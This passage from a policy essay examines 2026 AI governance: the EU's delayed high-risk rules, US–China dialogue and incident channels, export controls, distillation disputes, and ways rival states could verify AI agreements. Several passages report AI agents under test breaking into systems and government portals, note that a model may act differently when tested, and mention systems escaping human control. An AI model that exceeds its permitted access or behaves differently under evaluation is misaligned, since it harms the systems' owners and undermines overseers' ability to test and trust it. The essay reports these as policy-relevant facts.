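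The EU's retreat is the most important example. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's technology laws. The stated aim of the AI part was to improve Europe's competitiveness while protecting its citizens, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. Parliament and the member states agreed on the text in May 2026, and the Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

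Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or critical infrastructure, were due to start applying in August 2026. They now take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a product such as a lift or a toy (De Smedt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI*). Companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue also get lighter paperwork.

The Commission gave a different reason for the delay. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. "This is not about backing down from the rules", she told reporters, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer cited by The Decoder, also thought that companies could hardly have met the original deadline. A delay would therefore have been likely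 even without concerns about investment, but the unready standards do not explain the lighter paperwork.

The retreat also left the rules for frontier AI mostly in place. None of the changes De Smedt lists postpones the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the package gives the AI Office more power and bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Europe delayed its rules for companies that screen job applicants but kept its rules for OpenAI. This is roughly the approach that the evidence on m supports, because smaller companies are more sensitive to compliance costs and are not the ones that might lose control of a frontier model.

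Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry groups thought the EU was loosening its rules too slowly, while digital rights groups thought it was going too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, believes that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only bought time. If she is right, companies still face the same rules later and have an extra reason to wait before investing, because the EU might change the rules again.

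American pressure is separate from the fear of losing investment, though people easily confuse the two. Chatham House lists fear of a backlash from Washington among the reasons for the EU's shift, along with industry lobbying and worries about growth. In the model, m is how investors choose to respond when one country is stricter. A foreign government's tariff threat adds a cost that could remain even if every other country adopted the same rules. Europe could therefore find that m is small and still hesitate to adopt stricter rules.

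### The argument that oversight supports investment

Some supporters of regulation think that m can be negative, so that a country with good rules attracts investment. The best-known version of this idea is the economist Michael Porter's 1991 argument that strict environmental rules can push companies to innovate. Meyers and de Streel (2026) review the research in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, written for the Brussels think tank CERRE. They find reasonable evidence that regulation can redirect innovation and cause some that would not otherwise have happened. Whether regulation makes companies more productive overall is more controversial.

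Meyers and de Streel give examples of regulation that helped industry and regulation that did not. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in mobile networks after the EU required a single standard, GSM, that the two companies had helped to develop. But the GDPR did not produce the thriving privacy technology industry that legislators had hoped for. Meyers and de Streel conclude that rules help when they correct a real market failure, set ambitious goals, and leave companies free to choose how to meet them. Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators supported the project, and the conclusion does not especially suit either the companies or the regulators.

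They add that companies must have a workable alternative to whatever the rule discourages. Some frontier rules meet this condition, such as a duty to hire an outside auditor, which creates business for auditors and lets developers carry on once they comply. A ban on models that can improve themselves would be different, because a developer that wanted to automate its research might have no safer way to do it. Supporters of such a ban would have to defend it on safety grounds and accept losing some investment.

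Clear rules could also help by reducing uncertainty. Anthropic's investors could not have read the criteria behind the June export controls in advance, and a statute specifying when officials may withdraw a model would have made that risk easier to estimate. Investors do not seem to have been very worried, though, since within months Anthropic was heading for one of the highest valuations in the world.

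An accident could cost investors much more than compliance would. Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to give investors before selling shares, lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and powerful systems escaping human control among the risks, according to The National. In an editorial, the newspaper cites these risks as a reason for rigorous testing and independent safety assessments. The prospectus is limited evidence that accidents would cost more than compliance, because companies list every serious risk they can think of, partly so that shareholders cannot sue them later for hiding one. The list also does not show how likely these events are, how much they would cost, or whether any law would prevent them.

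In November 2026, the Bank of England warned of growing risks to the financial system from borrowing for AI, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and share prices depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expected. The Bank was concerned with debt and valuations and did not measure the effect of safety rules. Either a serious accident or an expensive new regulation might be disappointing enough to make lenders withdraw.

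Investors have one reason to want oversight of all developers. If one developer caused a disaster, governments would probably restrict the whole industry, and shareholders of careful developers would lose money too. A careful developer cannot protect its shareholders from that by spending more on its own safety. A country cannot fully protect its investors by regulating only domestic developers either, because the disaster could begin abroad.

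## Can rival powers agree and check each other?

The foreign developers that matter most to the American and Chinese governments are each other's. In 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither has agreed in writing to limit what its developers build.

### What the two governments have agreed

President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI side by side, and they are almost identical. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet again by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list, which Xinhua published as *China and the United States reach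 eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, neither government had announced by 5 December that the channel was working.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the boldest claim about the meeting, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions this. The table separates the published texts from officials' later remarks. Those remarks come mainly from Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) and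 *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik on a speech Bessent gave on 10 November.

| Subject | In writing | What officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both governments will exchange views on risks and benefits | Bessent expects them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release |
| Incident channel | Both governments will establish one | Bessent said it would let either side promptly warn the other |
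| Human control of AI in general | China's account of Shenzhen has Xi calling for it | Trump said AI needs careful watching |
| Military decisions | Nothing | Bessent said humans must always be involved |
| Joint rules | Nothing | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "reasonable regulations" |

Bessent described the military understanding in two ways in the same interview. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much weaker. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the order would satisfy the second version but probably not the first. The difference could soon matter, because the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

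An earlier pledge was narrower but better documented. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House statement recorded this and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Anyone can quote that text to either government, whereas the Shenzhen understanding depends on one American official's memory of a conversation.

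At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not permit it. But in a Fox News interview the same week, he said he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety, as Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* reports. He may have meant that two governments could agree on a few rules without a global body. If so, he is closer to Xi on what the rules should be than on where to negotiate them, since China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

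### Export controls and copied models

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can still buy under licence is the H200. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips.

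China also proposed controls in October, when its commerce ministry drafted export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app, and that the ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable.

These controls could hinder the dialogue. Two governments that compare ways of testing a model's hacking ability may have to reveal something about how capable their best models are, and officials who have just restricted exports to protect a lead will be reluctant to do that. Trump told reporters in September that he did not want to share American advances while the United States was ahead, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*.

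American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means asking a stronger model a very large number of questions and training another model on its answers. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported.

Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. They have a point, since developers everywhere use it and it is not illegal in itself. The American complaint has a stronger basis in contract, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the models' outputs to build competitors. The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed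 the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

How much of China's progress comes from distillation matters for oversight as well as trade. If distillation explains most of it, a slowdown by American developers would slow Chinese developers too. If Chinese developers would have advanced almost as fast without it, the main effect of an American slowdown would be that the United States loses its lead. Distillation also lets a company reach a given level of ability with less computing power, which makes any agreement based on computing power harder to enforce.

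The accusation came 15 days before Xi arrived in Washington, but the two governments still agreed on the incident channel. So far, mistrust has affected what they will sign more than whether they talk.

### What inspectors could check

Suppose the two countries agreed not to use any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power until it had passed a set of safety tests. Each would want to know that the other was complying. Verification would take four steps, each needed to resolve a question left open by the one before.

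1. **Count the chips.** Frontier training takes thousands of advanced chips, and few companies make them. Governments already have export licences and customs data, and manufacturers have sales records. A register that both countries could inspect is only a proposal. These records would miss chips that never cross a border, and that gap will grow as China makes more of its own.
2. **Find the data centres.** Satellites can photograph large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and neither government needs the other's permission to look. This method exists and works best for the biggest sites. A photograph does not show whose model is running inside, or what the chips are doing.
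3. **Identify large training runs.** The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so an inspector needs some record of how a data centre uses them. Belfield's plan would give auditors anonymised usage reports. Other researchers propose security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them. No two rival governments use any of these methods on each other. The records would also miss gains in ability that need little computing power, such as those from distillation or better algorithms.
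4. **Check the test results.** An AI security institute, or an evaluator that both sides accept, would repeat the developer's tests. The institutes have already tested downloadable models together, and METR examines unreleased ones inside Anthropic, but no such arrangement connects American and Chinese developers. A test misses any danger it was not designed to find, and a model may act differently under test. The inspector would also need proof that the developer was using the same model it had submitted.

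In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues found that states could eventually combine six largely independent ways to check each other's compliance. One relies on features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that evaded one method could still be caught by another. But many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

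The methods that rely on people need the least new technology, so they could probably start first, but they depend on staff being free to talk. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about a violation might face prosecution for revealing secrets, and that risk is probably greater in China than in the United States.

Access is the harder problem. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They think the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home. They wrote this in March, before the summer's incidents, but neither government has since offered the other any access.

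A monitoring device could reveal less than a human inspector. It might report only that a training run had stayed under the agreed limit, without showing the model or the data. But each country would still have to trust the device. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. Beijing would be at least as suspicious of an American chip openly designed to report on its user, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese one. The two countries would probably have to design the device together and let each side take sample devices apart.

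Some people on the Chinese side are interested in mutual checks. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's November report, whose contributors mostly work in China but do not speak for its government, proposes starting with a review of companies' records and adding tests and hardware checks later. The records review would not require anyone to hand over a model.

None of these methods would do much to verify the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Missile launchers can be counted in satellite images, but the images cannot show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it in two seconds. The pledge is easy to make and may still influence how each military trains its officers, but neither side should rely on it in a war.

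### Whether progress needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can overcome these barriers. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when doing nothing hurts governments and companies too much to ignore. A disaster could make such progress possible by leaving less time for decisions and weakening the people who would normally block them. They do not want a crisis, and they warn that governments could easily waste the brief opportunity it would create.

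Wilkinson and colleagues draw their evidence from other fields. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments adopted binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, including one that September on early notification of accidents. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. After the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, countries strengthened their national cyber authorities. But the response to COVID-19 was disjointed, which shows that a crisis does not guarantee cooperation. They conclude that governments do best when the institutions, experts and monitoring they need already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, had existed for almost thirty years before the Chernobyl accident.

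They recommend six kinds of preparation. By December 2026, most had barely begun:

- **Treaty texts drafted in advance, with agreed red lines.** Campaigners have proposed red lines, but governments have not adopted any.
- **AI security institutes with a formal role in a crisis.** The institutes' international network concentrates on measurement and has no emergency powers.
- **Technical means to intervene, such as shutdown protocols.** The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to maintain ways to shut their models down. No international body can order them to do so.
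- **A plan for explaining a crisis to the public** without causing panic or blaming the wrong party. No government appears to have agreed one with another.
- **Diplomatic back-channels and networks of experts.** The US–China incident channel is the clearest progress on the list.
- **Better sharing of information between companies and governments.** Some laws now require incident reports, but California's did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

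The events of 2026 partly test the argument. Besides the July break-in, OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government portal and several US government web pages, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. These incidents led to the September call, the White House accord and the Paris Call, but not to a binding international agreement.

Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that none of this was a crisis as they use the word. They describe the events that change policy as rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm and hold public attention. The summer's incidents were visible, but nobody died and the victims recovered quickly. Leaders also disagreed about what had happened. State legislators spoke of a "warning shot", while Trump called warnings about AI taking control a hoax. Wilkinson and colleagues say that how people frame an incident helps determine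 whether it leads to action, so the weak response fits their account.

That reply also makes the argument hard to disprove, because whenever an incident doesn't lead to a treaty, supporters can say it was not bad enough. The examples are also weak evidence, because people tend to forget the disasters that didn't lead to new institutions. The EU and California both passed binding AI laws without waiting for a disaster, though each was legislating only for its own market.

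Smaller incidents did lead to limited changes during the year. OpenAI paused training twice, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave evaluators access. The incidents may also have contributed to the US–China channel, since Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover AI agents that nobody can control. But he was also worried about terrorists and criminals getting cyber and biological weapons, so the incidents were at most one reason for the channel.

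A crisis could also push the two countries apart. Chernobyl happened in one country, and nobody thought the Soviet Union had done it on purpose. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in several American cities, officials would first ask whether China was responsible. Bessent already says Chinese models are behind the AI-based attacks the United States sees. A disaster traced to one of those models might bring tighter chip controls instead of a treaty. The preparations are still worth making because most are cheap and would also help governments deal with an ordinary incident.

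### What limited deals can do without trust

An incident channel can work between governments that do not trust each other, because each has its own reason to use it. Suppose an American model under test breaks into a Chinese power company's network. If Washington says nothing, Beijing may conclude that the US military did it and retaliate. A quick warning protects the United States as much as China. China would not have to trust the warning, since its engineers could check the details against what they found on the network.

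A government also risks little if it alone gives warnings, so a warning channel is easier to agree on than a joint slowdown. In a slowdown, a country can lose heavily if it alone is careful, as in the two-country model where the outcome depends on trust.

Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, made a similar argument in Doha on 5 December. She called for a hotline between Western countries and China because one side could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate act. Governments could use it to warn each other early, check facts and discuss a response while the cause was still unclear, Hà Nội Mới reports.

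But a government can pass on only what it knows. If the victim of the July break-in had been a company in Shanghai, Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing until OpenAI realised that its own tests were responsible. The channel therefore depends on what developers must report to their own governments, and how quickly. It also needs a list of incidents that warrant a call. Without one, either side could stay silent about an embarrassing failure and later say that it had not seemed serious enough to report.

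The two countries' militaries already have a limited deal of this kind. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in 1998, their officers meet to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. They met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, the same week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The officers review how well both sides have followed a set of rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, without having to settle who owns the South China Sea or what should happen to Taiwan.

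The agreement has lasted through nearly three decades of rivalry, but it has failed when relations were at their worst. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. During a crisis, when a channel is most useful, a government may want to show its anger by not answering.

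AI incidents would be harder to handle than encounters at sea. A ship has a flag and a captain, and both navies can see it, but an AI agent may belong to a private company that has lost track of it. Investigators may need days to identify the agent. Washington and Beijing would have to practise with invented incidents before a real one occurs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for them to develop a "habit of talking".

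The choice of officials to lead the dialogue is another weakness. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and preparations for the next, set for 27 November, went through the two countries' trade talks, according to the Taiwanese news site udn. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior attention but also ties it to disputes over tariffs and chips. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the two governments extended their trade truce, which had been due to expire on 10 November, by only two months. If the truce collapses in January, either government could suspend the AI talks in protest, as China did with the maritime talks.
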